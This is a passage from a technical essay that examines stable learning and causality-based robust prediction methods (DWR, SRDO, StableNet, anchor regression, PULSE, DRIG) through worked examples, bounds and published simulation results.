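A more basic weakness is that two variables with zero covariance can still be dependent. Independence is guaranteed only if all their powers are uncorrelated too, and DWR decorrelates only the first powers. In the pharmacy example, S and V already have zero covariance in the training data, for the same reason that S and Y do. Equal weights therefore satisfy the decorrelation condition, and if we learn the weights first, V keeps its coefficient of 0.56.

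The paper suggests that analysts can include higher powers of the inputs. Decorrelating S² from V would solve the problem here, but an analyst who thought of S² could just add it to the regression. The suggestion is more useful when there are many possible terms and too little data to estimate all their coefficients.

Kuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Balance-Subsampled Stable Prediction* that global balancing has a similar gap, because it balances inputs only in pairs. Suppose S1 and S2 are fair coins, the outcome is 1 when they match, and V is usually 1 when they match. V is independent of each coin taken alone, so pairwise balancing makes no correction, although V predicts the outcome well. They propose selecting a subset of the cases instead of weighting all of them. Their selection rule, borrowed from the design of experiments, is that in any t columns of the selected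 data, every combination of values must appear equally often. With t = 3, this would make V independent of the two coins together. Larger values of t remove more complicated dependence but require more of the possible combinations to be present in the data.

### Weights from a classifier

The sample reweighted decorrelation operator (SRDO) of Shen and colleagues aims at full independence. It works as follows:

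1. Build a second data set by filling each column with values drawn at random from the same column of the real data. Each input keeps its own distribution, but the links between inputs disappear.
2. Label the shuffled rows 1 and the real rows 0, and train a classifier to tell them apart.
3. For each real row, take the classifier's odds that the row is shuffled, P(shuffled)/P(real), and use these odds as the row's weight.
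4. Divide the weights by their average and fit the model with them.

Row types that are more common in the shuffled data than in the real data get large weights. With equal numbers of real and shuffled rows, a perfect classifier would give the pharmacy data these weights:

| Dose | V | Share of real rows | Share of shuffled rows | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1 | 0.533 | 0.400 | 0.75 |
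| Wrong | 0 | 0.133 | 0.267 | 2 |
| Correct | 1 | 0.067 | 0.200 | 3 |
| Correct | 0 | 0.267 | 0.133 | 0.5 |

Stable learning gives more weight to the prescriptions where the software was mistaken and less to the others. In the weighted data, the flag is equally common among right and wrong doses, so its coefficient is zero.

However, the coefficient on S is also zero, because low and high doses still cancel, so the weighted model predicts 2/3 for everyone. SRDO has estimated V's coefficient correctly and protected the predictor against changes in V, but the model doesn't capture how doses cause harm. With a linear model, the weights can remove the unstable input here but can't recover the true model.

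Shen and colleagues give a different reason for making the inputs independent than the earlier work did. They show that when inputs are nearly collinear, even a small amount of misspecification can produce an arbitrarily large error in the coefficients, however much data there is. Making the inputs independent removes the collinearity but makes the estimates noisier. This argument doesn't need causal language. The original reasoning was that weighting makes the inputs independent, independence reveals the causal variables, and those variables give stable prediction. Cui and Zhang openly drop the causal step in what they call a "more direct logic".

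The method still needs a form of overlap. If a combination of input values appears among the shuffled rows but never among the real ones, no real row can receive its weight. Shen and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist if the density of the training inputs stays within fixed limits of a uniform density.

### What the weights can identify

For several years, the support for these methods was mostly experimental. *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proved what the methods identify under ideal conditions. The paper, whose authors again include Cui and Tong Zhang, treats weighting as a way to select inputs by fitting weighted least squares and keeping the inputs with nonzero coefficients.

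They call a set of inputs S a stable variable set if

E[Y | S] = E[Y | X],

so that the other inputs don't change the expected outcome once S is known. The minimal stable variable set is one from which we cannot remove anything. It is unique if every combination of input values has positive density. Without that condition it might not be, since if two inputs were exact copies of each other, either could stand in for both.

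The theorem assumes infinite data and weights that make all the inputs independent. It has two parts:

- Every input outside the minimal stable variable set gets a coefficient of zero, whichever such weights we use.
- For every input inside the set, there are some such weights that give it a nonzero coefficient.

To prove the first part, note that the weights depend only on X, so weighting does not change E[Y | X]. If input i is outside the minimal set, E[Y | X] depends only on the other inputs. The weights make input i independent of those inputs, so its weighted covariance with Y is zero. When the inputs are independent, each coefficient equals the input's weighted covariance with Y divided by its variance, so the coefficient of input i is also zero. This argument does not require the true relation to be linear.

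The second part is a weaker guarantee, because the weights that an algorithm learns may not be the ones that reveal the input. Xu and colleagues say that the method fails to identify an input only in very rare cases, when the input affects Y but has no linear correlation with it after weighting. The pharmacy is an ordinary example of such a case, since the same thing happens whenever an input has a symmetric distribution and deviations in either direction have the same effect. A different weighting, in which S = 1 is twice as common as each of the other values, would give S a coefficient of 0.09 in a regression with an intercept. SRDO isn't designed to produce that weighting, because it keeps each input's original distribution.

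Xu and colleagues tested the selection on simulated data with five stable and five unstable inputs. They created misleading correlations by preferentially sampling cases in which two of the unstable inputs were close to the predictable part of Y. Each method used 10,000 training cases to choose five inputs. A small neural network trained on those inputs then made predictions in ten test environments, and the correlation was reversed in five of them. SRDO and DWR generally chose inputs better than eight alternatives, including the Lasso and random forests. DWR failed when Y had a complex nonlinear form and the misleading correlation was strong, as expected, because it removes only linear dependence.

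This is good evidence that the theory also holds for finite samples when its assumptions are met. But the simulation is designed to meet those assumptions, and every method is given the number of inputs to choose.

### Stable variables that are not causes

If Y = f(S) + ε, with ε independent of all the inputs, the minimal stable variable set is the set of direct causes of Y. Xu and colleagues describe this as the typical case. In general, either set can contain variables that the other lacks.

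The minimal stable variable set can include inputs that aren't causes, such as the laboratory's reading X2. With normally distributed noise, the best prediction in training is E[Y | X1, X2] = (X1 + X2)/2. This depends on both the reading and the toxin exposure X1, so both belong to the set, although only X1 is a cause. Weights that depend only on X1 and X2 don't change this expectation, and because it is linear, weighted least squares returns the same coefficients, (1/2, 1/2). Even perfect weights would therefore reproduce the ordinary predictor, which does badly when the laboratory becomes much less precise.

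This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that only P(X) changes between environments. A less precise laboratory changes P(Y | X). "Stable" in the set's name thus means stable under covariate shift, and a set chosen from one environment may be useless when P(Y | X) changes.

A missing cause has a similar effect. If the data don't include the phase of the moon, nighttime brightness helps to predict tidal range and belongs to the set, even though it doesn't cause the tides.

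The minimal stable variable set can also leave out a cause. Xu and colleagues give an example in which X1 determines the mean of Y, while X2 determines only how widely Y varies around it. X2 is a cause of Y, but it does not help predict the mean, so it is not in the set. It is in the Markov boundary, the smallest set of inputs that makes all the others irrelevant to the whole distribution of Y. Leaving out X2 does not increase a predictor's squared error, but someone who wanted the true model in order to understand Y would be missing one of its causes.

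The full set of inputs always satisfies the definition of a stable variable set, because E[Y | X] equals itself. Under covariate shift, a learner that could estimate any conditional expectation would do just as well with the unstable inputs as without them. The minimal set is useful only because real learners have limited data and limited models, as adding S² in the pharmacy example showed.

### Deep networks

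All these methods assume that each input is meaningful by itself. A single pixel isn't, so extending the methods to images required balancing the features that a network computes from the pixels. *Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2021) did this with StableNet. Its motivating example was a set of training photographs in which most of the dogs are in water, so a network learns to associate water with the label "dog".

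StableNet needs a measure of dependence that detects more than linear correlation but takes little computation. It passes each feature through a few randomly chosen cosine functions of the form √2 cos(ωx + φ); the authors found five to be enough. For each pair of features, it computes the weighted covariances between the cosines of one and those of the other, and sums their squares. It learns the weights that minimize the total over all pairs. This measure can detect the dependence that DWR misses in the pharmacy example, because a cosine can take similar values at S = −1 and S = 1 but a different value at S = 0.

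Training alternates between updating the network on the weighted images and updating the image weights for the new features. Networks train on small batches, and weights that make the features independent within one batch may not do so across the data set. StableNet therefore stores running averages of earlier features and weights, and combines them with the current batch whenever it learns new weights. After training, the network makes predictions without the image weights.

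Zhang and colleagues show maps of the image regions that influence the prediction. ResNet-18, a standard network of the time, responded to both the dog and the water, while StableNet responded mostly to the dog. These maps suggest that the method worked as intended, but they are weak evidence about the theory behind it. Xu and colleagues' theorem concerns weighted least squares with fixed inputs, whereas StableNet learns its features during training. A single feature may respond to both dogs and water, and making it independent of the other features wouldn't separate the two. Xu and colleagues also warn that their definitions may not apply to classification with more than two classes.

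Other researchers applied the same two steps, learning weights and then training on the weighted data, in new areas. *Improving Multi-Interest Network with Stable Learning* (2022), a paper on recommender systems, describes these steps as the common framework of most stable-learning work and mentions StableGNN, a version for graph neural networks.

### Work since the theorem

Later papers have mostly tried to make the method work with realistic amounts of data. In *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence*, Yu, Cui and colleagues (2022) argue that weighting a finite sample can almost never make the inputs fully independent, so unstable inputs can keep substantial coefficients. They add a penalty that favours models with few inputs. They also prove that if weighting makes the correlations between stable and unstable inputs weak enough, the probability that the Lasso selects exactly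 the stable inputs approaches 1 as the sample grows.

The theorem allows the model to omit a nonlinear term only if that term is uncorrelated with the linear part. This condition rules out the kind of correlation that gave the flag its coefficient in the pharmacy example. For strongly nonlinear outcomes, a neural network that learns which inputs to switch off replaces the Lasso and is used with SRDO's weights.

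*Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps the existing ways of learning weights but averages the weights from several random starts, which reduces the variance that weighting adds. Both papers still assume that P(Y | X) is the same in every environment, so neither offers a remedy for an input like the laboratory reading.

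## Which errors does stable learning accept, and which does it remove?

The tutorial by Cui and Zhang, with its "more emphasis on Bias", invites a simple summary: stable learning accepts more bias in return for steadier predictions. Whether that is right depends on what "bias" means, so it helps to separate three quantities:

- Coefficient bias is the systematic gap between the estimated coefficients and those of the true model. More data do not reduce it.
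- Variance is how much the estimates change from one training sample to another. It shrinks as the sample grows.
- Excess training risk is how much higher a predictor's risk in the training environment is than the lowest achievable there.

In the laboratory example, least squares has coefficient bias but no excess training risk, and the reverse is true of the causal predictor. Variance hardly matters for either because, with 10,000 cases, no coefficient has a standard error above 0.01.

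With squared error, the excess training risk of a predictor f is

E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²],

the average squared gap between f and the best possible prediction from the inputs. The usual decomposition of prediction error into bias and variance counts the systematic part of this gap as bias too. So the causal predictor is unbiased as an estimate of the true model but biased as a prediction of the training outcomes. The simple summary is right about prediction and wrong about coefficients.

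*Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift* splits each fitted coefficient into the input's own effect and a part that depends on how the input correlates with terms the model omits. Its method, DWR, aims to remove the second part, although the paper acknowledges that keeping it would improve predictions on data similar to the training data.

Stable learning can drop all but the stable inputs without raising the training risk, because these inputs, as Xu and colleagues define them, give the same expected outcome as all the inputs together. In the pharmacy example, weighting raised the training error only because the linear model lacked S². By contrast, any predictor that ignores the laboratory's reading has an excess training risk of at least 0.5, however flexible it is.

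### How collinearity magnifies a small misspecification

The case that Shen and colleagues make for reweighting is about coefficient bias. They write the outcome as

Y = β·x + b(x) + ε,

where b(x) is the part that a linear model misses and never exceeds δ in size. They assume that β is the same in every environment but that b may change. Even with unlimited data, least squares can miss β by some vector Δ, because it tries to fit b(x) as well. A short argument limits how long Δ can be:

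1. Apart from a constant, Δ·x is the linear function that best fits b(x) in the training data. A least-squares fit can't vary more than the thing it fits, so the variance of Δ·x is at most δ².
2. Let γ² be the smallest eigenvalue of the inputs' covariance matrix. This is the lowest variance that any combination of the inputs can have if its coefficients form a vector of length 1. The variance of Δ·x is therefore at least γ² times the squared length of Δ.
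3. Together these give a length of at most δ/γ.

Shen and colleagues' bound, including the intercept, is 2δ/γ + δ. For two inputs with variance 1 and correlation ρ, γ² = 1 − ρ, so the limit δ/γ is δ when the inputs are uncorrelated, 3.2δ at a correlation of 0.9 and 10δ at 0.99.

Suppose the inputs are two thermometers whose readings always differ by 0.1 degrees, with either one equally likely to be higher, and b(x) is 1 when the first reads higher and −1 when the second does. Least squares can fit b(x) perfectly in training by adding 10 to the first coefficient and subtracting 10 from the second, since 10 × 0.1 = 1. But if the thermometers differ by 2 degrees in a new environment, these changes shift the prediction by 20, while b(x) is still no larger than 1. The error in the coefficients has length 14.1, which is exactly the limit for this example's γ of 0.071.

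If the model is correctly specified, so that b(x) is zero, there is no misspecification error for correlation to magnify. Least squares is then unbiased however strongly the inputs correlate, as long as no input is an exact combination of the others. *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift* therefore overstates the danger when it treats correlation between stable and unstable inputs as enough to bias the estimates.

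Shen and colleagues define their goal as a coefficient error of order δ that does not depend on γ. They add, "This means we tolerate bias caused by collinearity." Here "tolerate" only makes sense as "withstand", not "accept", because collinearity can't inflate an error that doesn't depend on γ. They do accept the bias of order δ that comes from misspecification itself. In their slides, Cui and Zhang call the large coefficient errors under collinearity "estimation bias" and present reweighting as the cure, which fits this reading. By "more emphasis on Bias", they therefore probably mean more effort to remove coefficient bias.

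### What reweighting costs

Reweighting can raise γ only if the data include cases where the inputs differ substantially. The thermometers never differ by more than 0.1 degrees, so no weighting would help.

Suppose two inputs are each 1 half the time and −1 half the time, and they agree in 80% of cases. Their correlation is 0.6 and γ is 0.63. Weighting each agreeing case by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each disagreeing case by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 makes the inputs independent. This raises γ to 1 and lowers the limit on coefficient bias from 1.58δ to δ.

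The cost is that the results now depend heavily on a minority of the cases. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

which equals n divided by the mean squared weight when the weights average 1. Here the mean squared weight is 0.8 × 0.39 + 0.2 × 6.25 = 1.56, so 1,000 cases are worth 640. If the noise has standard deviation σ, Shen and colleagues find a total coefficient error of order

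δ/γ + (σ/γ) × √(mean squared weight / n),

with γ now computed from the weighted data. Only the noise term shrinks as the sample grows. In a small sample, the extra noise can outweigh the reduction in bias.

But the effective sample size can exaggerate the loss of precision. In the example with two inputs, weighting makes the coefficients essentially no noisier. The agreeing cases determine the sum of the two coefficients and the disagreeing cases determine their difference, so changing the balance between the two kinds of case affects neither. Even without weighting, collinearity makes the least squares coefficients as imprecise as they would be with 640 cases whose inputs were uncorrelated. Only the intercept gets noisier, with a 25% higher standard error.

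With continuous inputs the loss can be much worse. For two normally distributed inputs with correlation ρ, the weights that make them exactly independent have a mean square of

(1 − ρ²)/√(1 − 4ρ²).

For two normally distributed inputs, the weights that make them independent without changing either one's distribution have a mean square of 1.4 at a correlation of 0.4, and an infinite one from 0.5 upwards. Cases with one high and one low input are so rare in the correlated data that the few that occur need enormous weights. In practice, an algorithm has to use milder weights, which leave some of the correlation and therefore some of the coefficient bias.

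Xu and colleagues' bound on the squared coefficient error reflects this choice. One part of the bound comes from the finite sample, and it shrinks with n but grows with the largest weight allowed. Another part comes from errors in the weights, and a larger sample reduces it only if the weights also improve. DWR's cap on the mean squared weight also limits the noise. Since its weights average about 1, a cap of 2 keeps the effective sample size to at least roughly half the actual sample size.

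*Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) gives another reason to monitor the effective sample size, showing that a larger one gives a tighter bound on the error after weighting. Its result is for weighting towards the distribution the predictor will be used on, which is unknown in stable learning.

### A simulation with a correctly specified model

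Shen and colleagues tested their method, SRDO, on ten normally distributed inputs arranged in five correlated pairs. The table gives their results for a training correlation of 0.9. Coefficient error is the sum of the absolute errors in the ten coefficients, averaged over 30 runs. Prediction error is the root-mean-square error, averaged over test environments with different correlations. The standard deviation across environments is in brackets.

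| Training cases | Coefficient error, least squares | Coefficient error, SRDO | Prediction error, least squares | Prediction error, SRDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.241 | 3.421 | 1.382 (0.153) | 1.385 (0.126) |
| 2,000 | 3.184 | 2.810 | 1.613 (0.263) | 1.384 (0.150) |
| 10,000 | 3.168 | 2.762 | 1.574 (0.243) | 1.269 (0.093) |

This appears to match the theory's prediction. With 500 cases the added variance cancels the benefit, and with more cases the reduction in bias outweighs the added variance. Coefficient error also fell less at weaker correlations. With 1,000 cases and a correlation of 0.5, it fell only from 1.528 to 1.402.

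The problem is that Shen and colleagues set b(x) to x·v, where v is the eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue, which gives the combination of inputs that varies least. This is the most damaging direction in the bound, but x·v is linear in the inputs, so the outcome is x·(β + v) plus noise, which a linear model can represent perfectly. With unlimited data, any weighting based on X alone gives the same coefficients as least squares, β + v. In a finite sample, weighting changes the noise around β + v but not the average estimate.

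This makes the fall in coefficient error hard to explain. With 10,000 cases, noise can account for only about 0.2 of the least-squares error of 3.168, so v must account for nearly 3.0. Reweighting should leave that part unchanged and add some noise, as it seems to do with 500 cases, so it should not lower the average error to 2.762. If the error did fall that far, something else in the experiment must be responsible, perhaps a difference in v between the two methods' runs.

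The noise has a standard deviation of 1, so least squares would have a prediction error close to 1 in every environment if β + v also held in the test data. Its average error of 1.574 implies that b(x) changed between training and testing. This change agrees with the assumption that only β is stable, but it makes the test a conditional shift, which weights based on X cannot correct. Shen and colleagues say that they chose the most accurate estimate from training before measuring prediction error. If they meant the run whose coefficients were closest to β, this choice favours the method with more variable estimates.

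The bound has its own proof, so none of this affects it. But the simulation is poor evidence that reweighting removes coefficient bias, because testing this requires an omitted term that is nonlinear in the inputs, like S² in the pharmacy example. Later simulations include such a term.

### Reducing the variance

DWR is designed to decorrelate every pair of inputs, even when both are stable. Decorrelating stable inputs from each other is wasteful, because their correlation doesn't give an unstable input a misleading coefficient. In Yu and colleagues' 2022 simulations, where the stable inputs had correlations of 0.9 with each other, DWR's effective sample size fell to as little as a tenth of the actual sample size.

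Their sparse variable independence (SVI) method avoids much of this waste by working in rounds. It starts with DWR's weights and fits a model that tends to use few inputs. This model estimates the probability μⱼ that each input j is stable. SVI then learns new weights, using an objective in which the covariance of inputs i and j is multiplied by 1 − μᵢμⱼ. For two inputs with probabilities of 0.9, this factor is 0.19, so SVI mostly leaves their correlation alone. For one input at 0.9 and another at 0.1, the factor is 0.91. After the last round, SVI fits an ordinary regression to the selected inputs.

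The outcome in these simulations includes a product of three stable inputs, S1S2S3, which the fitted linear model omits. The table lists prediction errors across test environments after training on 1,000 cases.

| Method | Average error | Standard deviation | Highest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.435 | 0.084 | 0.572 |
| Input selection without weights | 0.498 | 0.133 | 0.694 |
| DWR | 0.586 | 0.043 | 0.676 |
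| SVI, one round | 0.374 | 0.023 | 0.413 |
| SVI | 0.356 | 0.020 | 0.415 |

DWR halves the spread of errors across environments compared with least squares, but its errors are higher on average and in the worst environment, so the smaller spread is of little benefit. Selecting inputs without weights also does worse than least squares. Only combining selection with weights does better, and most of the advantage appears after one round. With 2,000 cases, DWR's average error drops to 0.421, about the same as the 0.428 of least squares.

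SVI lowers the variance partly by allowing some bias in the coefficients. Its final regression is unweighted, and the stable inputs are still strongly correlated, so their coefficients partly reflect the omitted product. This bias does little harm in the simulation, where the environments differ mainly in how an unstable input relates to the stable ones. It could do more harm if the relations among the stable inputs changed.

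Sample weight averaging (SAWA), the 2025 method of Yu and colleagues, instead averages ten sets of weights learned from different random starts. For DWR, they justify this using a stricter version of DWR's conditions, which requires all the weighted means and covariances to be zero. With p inputs and weights required to average 1, this gives p(p + 1)/2 + 1 linear equations. Ten inputs give 56 equations, so if any set of 1,000 weights satisfies them, infinitely many do. The average of several solutions is also a solution, and its mean squared weight is no higher than the average of theirs.

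Averaging reduces only the errors that differ between starts. It does not remove errors that all the sets share, for instance because the sets come from the same sample. Yu and colleagues found little improvement beyond ten sets.

In their simulation with strongly correlated stable inputs, averaging helped DWR at every sample size, but DWR still needed a lot of data to catch up with least squares:

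| Training cases | Measure | Least squares | DWR | DWR with SAWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Coefficient error | 0.895 | 1.432 | 1.308 |
| 1,000 | Average prediction error | 0.393 | 0.600 | 0.507 |
| 2,000 | Coefficient error | 0.815 | 0.693 | 0.667 |
| 2,000 | Average prediction error | 0.388 | 0.464 | 0.407 |
| 15,000 | Coefficient error | 0.765 | 0.614 | 0.557 |
| 15,000 | Average prediction error | 0.382 | 0.391 | 0.375 |

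With 2,000 cases, DWR estimates coefficients more accurately than least squares but predicts less accurately. One likely reason is that the model omits the product S1S2S3. In least squares, the coefficients on the stable inputs partly account for this product, which moves them away from their true values but improves predictions wherever those inputs remain correlated with each other. Removing this bias therefore discards useful information as well as misleading information.

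SVI's advantage also depends on the unstable inputs being only weakly correlated with each other. Yu and colleagues set the correlations to 0.7 among the stable inputs and among the unstable inputs, then trained on 1,000 cases with a strong misleading correlation. SVI had an average error of 0.706, compared with 0.602 for least squares and 0.488 for SRDO. Averaging SRDO's weights lowered its error to 0.465. With 2,000 cases, SVI's error fell to 0.458, while least squares stayed at 0.602.

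## When is the true model also the most robust predictor?

Cui and Zhang's claim that stability is "sufficient for robustness" is partly right in the laboratory example. The causal predictor's risk is 1 for every τ, so an imprecise laboratory doesn't increase its errors. But another predictor may have a lower worst-case risk, depending on how imprecise laboratories can get.

The calculation for laboratories with τ up to 3 also works for any other upper limit T. The best weight on the reading is b = 1/(1 + T), with a worst-case risk of T/(1 + T).

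| Largest possible τ | Best weight on the reading | Its worst-case risk | Its training risk | Worst-case risk, least squares from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 2.5 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 25 |
| No limit | 0 | 1 | 1 | No limit |

For any finite T, the causal predictor is not quite the most robust choice. Its worst-case risk exceeds the minimum by 1/(1 + T), which is 0.5 when T is 1 and 0.1 when T is 9.

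### Shifts of any strength

The last row of the table is a case of a general result that Bühlmann reviews. He considers every environment that neither acts on Y directly nor changes the mechanism that produces Y from its direct causes. The noise in that mechanism must also have the same distribution in every environment and be independent of the direct causes. The inputs can otherwise change in any way. The causal coefficients minimise the worst-case squared error over all these environments.

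The argument is short for a linear model. Let β be the causal coefficients and b any others. The error of b is

(β − b)·X + ε.

If b equals β, the error is just ε, and the risk is Var ε in every environment. If b differs from β, we can make the first term as large as we like by choosing an environment whose inputs vary widely enough, independently of ε, so the worst-case risk of b is infinite. *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE* (Jakobsen and Peters, 2022) describes the same result in terms of hard interventions, which set the inputs to new values regardless of what normally causes them.

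This argument depends on shifts in every direction. If strong shifts occur in only some directions, a different predictor may be more robust. Suppose that exposure to the toxin, X1, varies from place to place by any amount, but every laboratory has τ = 1. The error of least squares is (ε − η)/2, which doesn't involve X1, so its risk stays at 0.5, half that of the causal predictor, however much exposure changes. The causal predictor, which ignores the laboratory's reading, is more robust only if that reading can become less reliable.

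When Bühlmann's two conditions hold, the true model guarantees a limit on the risk. It gives the lowest worst-case risk only if the shifts can also be arbitrarily strong and affect every input that might mislead a predictor.

### Searching for an invariant relation

The minimax result is a reason to want the causal coefficients, but it doesn't provide a way to find them. Bühlmann traces the underlying idea to the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who recognised in 1943 that the relation between an outcome and its causes stays invariant when other things change. Invariant causal prediction, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced in 2016, reasons in the other direction, from invariance to causes:

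1. For every subset of the inputs, including the empty one, test whether Y has the same distribution given that subset in all the training environments.
2. Keep the subsets that pass.
3. Return only the inputs that appear in every subset kept.

If each test has a 5% error rate and the environments don't change the mechanism of Y, there is at least a 95% chance that every input the method returns is a direct cause of Y. This holds even if the environments don't differ, although the method will then usually return nothing. The guarantee doesn't limit how many true causes the method may miss. The number of subsets doubles with each added input, so Bühlmann recommends discarding irrelevant inputs first when there are many.

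Suppose we have data from two laboratories, with τ = 1 and τ = 3, whose patients have the same distribution of exposure. Severity has the same distribution in both laboratories given X1, but not given the reading, with or without X1. It also has the same distribution when we condition on nothing, so both {X1} and the empty set pass. These sets have no input in common, so the method returns no inputs. This answer is correct because it makes no false claim about causes, but it is useless for prediction.

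### Protection up to a chosen strength

Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen, Bühlmann and Peters published in 2021, aims for robust prediction directly. It uses an "anchor" A, an observed variable that affects the other variables without being affected by them. The label of the laboratory could be an anchor. For each candidate predictor, the method splits the prediction error into the part that a linear function of A can predict and the part that it can't. It then minimises

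E[(part unrelated to A)²] + γE[(part predicted by A)²].

With γ = 1, this is least squares. A larger γ penalises errors that differ systematically between values of the anchor.

The guarantee assumes a linear structural model, in which each variable is the sum of a linear function of its direct causes, noise, and any effect of the anchor. The predictor then has the lowest worst-case risk over shifts that are uncorrelated with the noise, lie in the directions in which the anchor moves the training data, and have a mean square at most γ times that of the anchor's shifts in training.

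For example, suppose both laboratories have τ = 1 but the second reads 2 units too high. With equally many patients from each, the offsets are 1 unit below and 1 unit above their average. The objective becomes

(1 − b)² + b² + γb²,

which is lowest at b = 1/(2 + γ). With γ = 9, the weight on the reading is 0.09. The worst-case risk is 0.91 over laboratories whose offset is up to 3 units from the average, although no training laboratory was more than 1 unit from it. As γ grows, the predictor approaches the causal one.

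Econometricians had been using closely related methods since the 1950s. The K-class estimators minimise

(1 − κ) × mean squared error + κ × mean square of the part of the error predicted by A.

A K-class estimator is least squares when κ = 0 and two-stage least squares when κ = 1. Two-stage least squares is a standard way to estimate causal effects when hidden variables affect both the inputs and the outcome. Jakobsen and Peters show that a K-class estimator with κ between 0 and 1 is the same as anchor regression with γ = 1/(1 − κ) if the fitted equation for Y doesn't include the anchors. In the offset example, γ = 9 corresponds to κ = 8/9.

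Jakobsen and Peters prove that for any fixed κ below 1, the estimator converges to the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk over bounded shifts in the anchors. This gives a new reason to use a κ below 1, even though the estimator then generally doesn't converge to the causal coefficients. The result holds even when there are too few anchors to identify those coefficients, or when an anchor affects Y directly and the analyst has wrongly left it out of the equation.

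They also propose PULSE, a way to choose the penalty from the data. It increases the penalty only until a statistical test no longer rejects the hypothesis that the prediction errors are uncorrelated with the anchors, so it searches for the best fit to the training data among the coefficients that pass the test. PULSE converges to the causal coefficients when the anchors can identify them. In simulations where the anchors only weakly affected the inputs, it often did better than two-stage least squares because its estimates stayed closer to least squares and so varied less between samples.

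However, the guarantee for a fixed κ doesn't cover penalties chosen from the data, including PULSE's. In the offset example, if the sample averages matched their true values and the test used a 5% level, PULSE would choose b ≈ 0.17 with 100 patients and b ≈ 0.02 with 10,000. These weights correspond to γ ≈ 4 and γ ≈ 50, which protect against offsets of up to about 2 and 7 units respectively. Collecting data from more patients would therefore protect the predictor against larger offsets, even if we didn't expect future laboratories to have them. This makes sense for estimating a causal effect, but it is a strange way to decide how robust a predictor should be.

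### Learning from changes in variance

Anchor regression learns only from differences in averages. If one laboratory is less precise than another but neither is biased, the average error is zero in both for every b. The penalty is then zero, and the method returns the least-squares fit to the pooled data for every γ.

*Causality-oriented robustness* introduces a method that also uses changes in variance: distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG). It picks one training environment as the reference, with risk R₀, and minimises

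R₀ + γ Σₑ ωₑ(Rₑ − R₀),

where the weights ωₑ add up to 1. With γ = 0, this is least squares in the reference environment, and with γ = 1 it is least squares on the pooled data. Larger values penalise predictors that do worse outside the reference environment.

The theory assumes that the same linear causal relations hold everywhere and that environments differ only in the noise. The noise includes outside changes to the inputs, to Y and to hidden variables. In its basic form, the theory also needs the noise in the reference environment to be no larger, in any direction, than in the others. If Sₑ is the matrix of second moments of the noise in environment e, DRIG has the lowest worst-case risk over all noise with a second-moment matrix of at most

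S₀ + γ Σₑ ωₑ(Sₑ − S₀).

"At most" means that no linear combination of the noise terms has a larger mean square than this matrix allows.

With two equally weighted laboratories at τ = 1 and τ = 3, and the more precise one as the reference, the objective is (1 − b)² + b²(1 + γ). The solution is b = 1/(2 + γ), and the set contains every τ up to 1 + γ. That solution is the best predictor in this section's first table, with T = 1 + γ. Choosing γ = 8 covers laboratories up to τ = 9, well beyond the training data. Group DRO on the same two laboratories would cover only those up to τ = 3, because it protects only against mixtures of the training environments.

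The shape of the set still comes from the training data, since DRIG only extrapolates the differences between the training environments to greater strengths.

*Causality-oriented robustness* also gives an example with a single input and a hidden variable that affects both it and the outcome. The causal coefficient is 2, but because of the hidden variable, least squares in the reference environment gives 2.5. The noise in X and the noise in Y each have variance 1, with a correlation of 0.5. If an independent shift with mean square s is added to X, a coefficient of 2 + c has risk

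1 − c + c²(1 + s).

The second training environment has s = 1.25. With γ = 5 and equal weights, DRIG gives a coefficient of about 2.12 and covers shifts up to s = 3.125. Its worst-case risk over that range is 0.94, compared with 1 for the causal coefficient and 1.53 for least squares. DRIG has a lower risk than the causal coefficient until s reaches 7.25, so the causal coefficient is safer only if shifts can be stronger than that.

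As γ grows, DRIG converges to the causal predictor if the environments shift the inputs in every direction and do not intervene on Y or the hidden variables. The laboratory example shows that these conditions are not always necessary. The table gives the results for two laboratories that differ in various ways, assuming unlimited data. Weights are listed for X1 and then X2, and each laboratory has τ = 1 unless stated otherwise.

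| Difference between the laboratories | Invariant causal prediction returns | Anchor regression, γ → ∞ | DRIG, γ → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of the reading (τ = 1 and 3) | Nothing | 0.67, 0.33 | 1, 0 |
| Offset of the reading (0 and 2) | Nothing | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Variance of exposure (1 and 3) | X1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Average exposure and offset (both 0, then both 2) | X1 | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33 |

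When only the variance of exposure differs, invariant causal prediction correctly identifies X1 as a cause, but the two robust methods keep half their weight on the reading. Each answer is right for its method's goal. The training data contain no evidence that the reading could become less reliable, and least squares is the most robust predictor when only exposure changes.

The last row is more worrying because exposure and the offset rise together, so a predictor can keep its average error at zero by balancing one against the other. Weights of 1/3 and 1/3 do this, and they are robust to any larger shift in which exposure and the offset rise by equal amounts. But if only the offset changes in a new laboratory, a third of that change enters the prediction. DRIG and anchor regression guarantee robustness against a specific class of shifts, and even with γ at infinity that class may be too narrow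 to force the predictor to match the true model.

### Two environments without a causal model

*Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) separates robustness from causality more completely. Its method assumes no structural model or reference environment, and needs only two environments in which the variables have finite second moments, meaning that the averages of their squares and products are finite. Y may depend on the inputs nonlinearly, and its mechanism may even differ between the environments.

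They start from the difference between a linear predictor's two risks, R₁ − R₂. Let G_Δ be the difference between the environments in E[XXᵀ], and Z_Δ the difference in E[XY]. Then the risk difference is flat, in the sense that its gradient is zero, at any coefficient vector β* that satisfies

G_Δ β* = Z_Δ.

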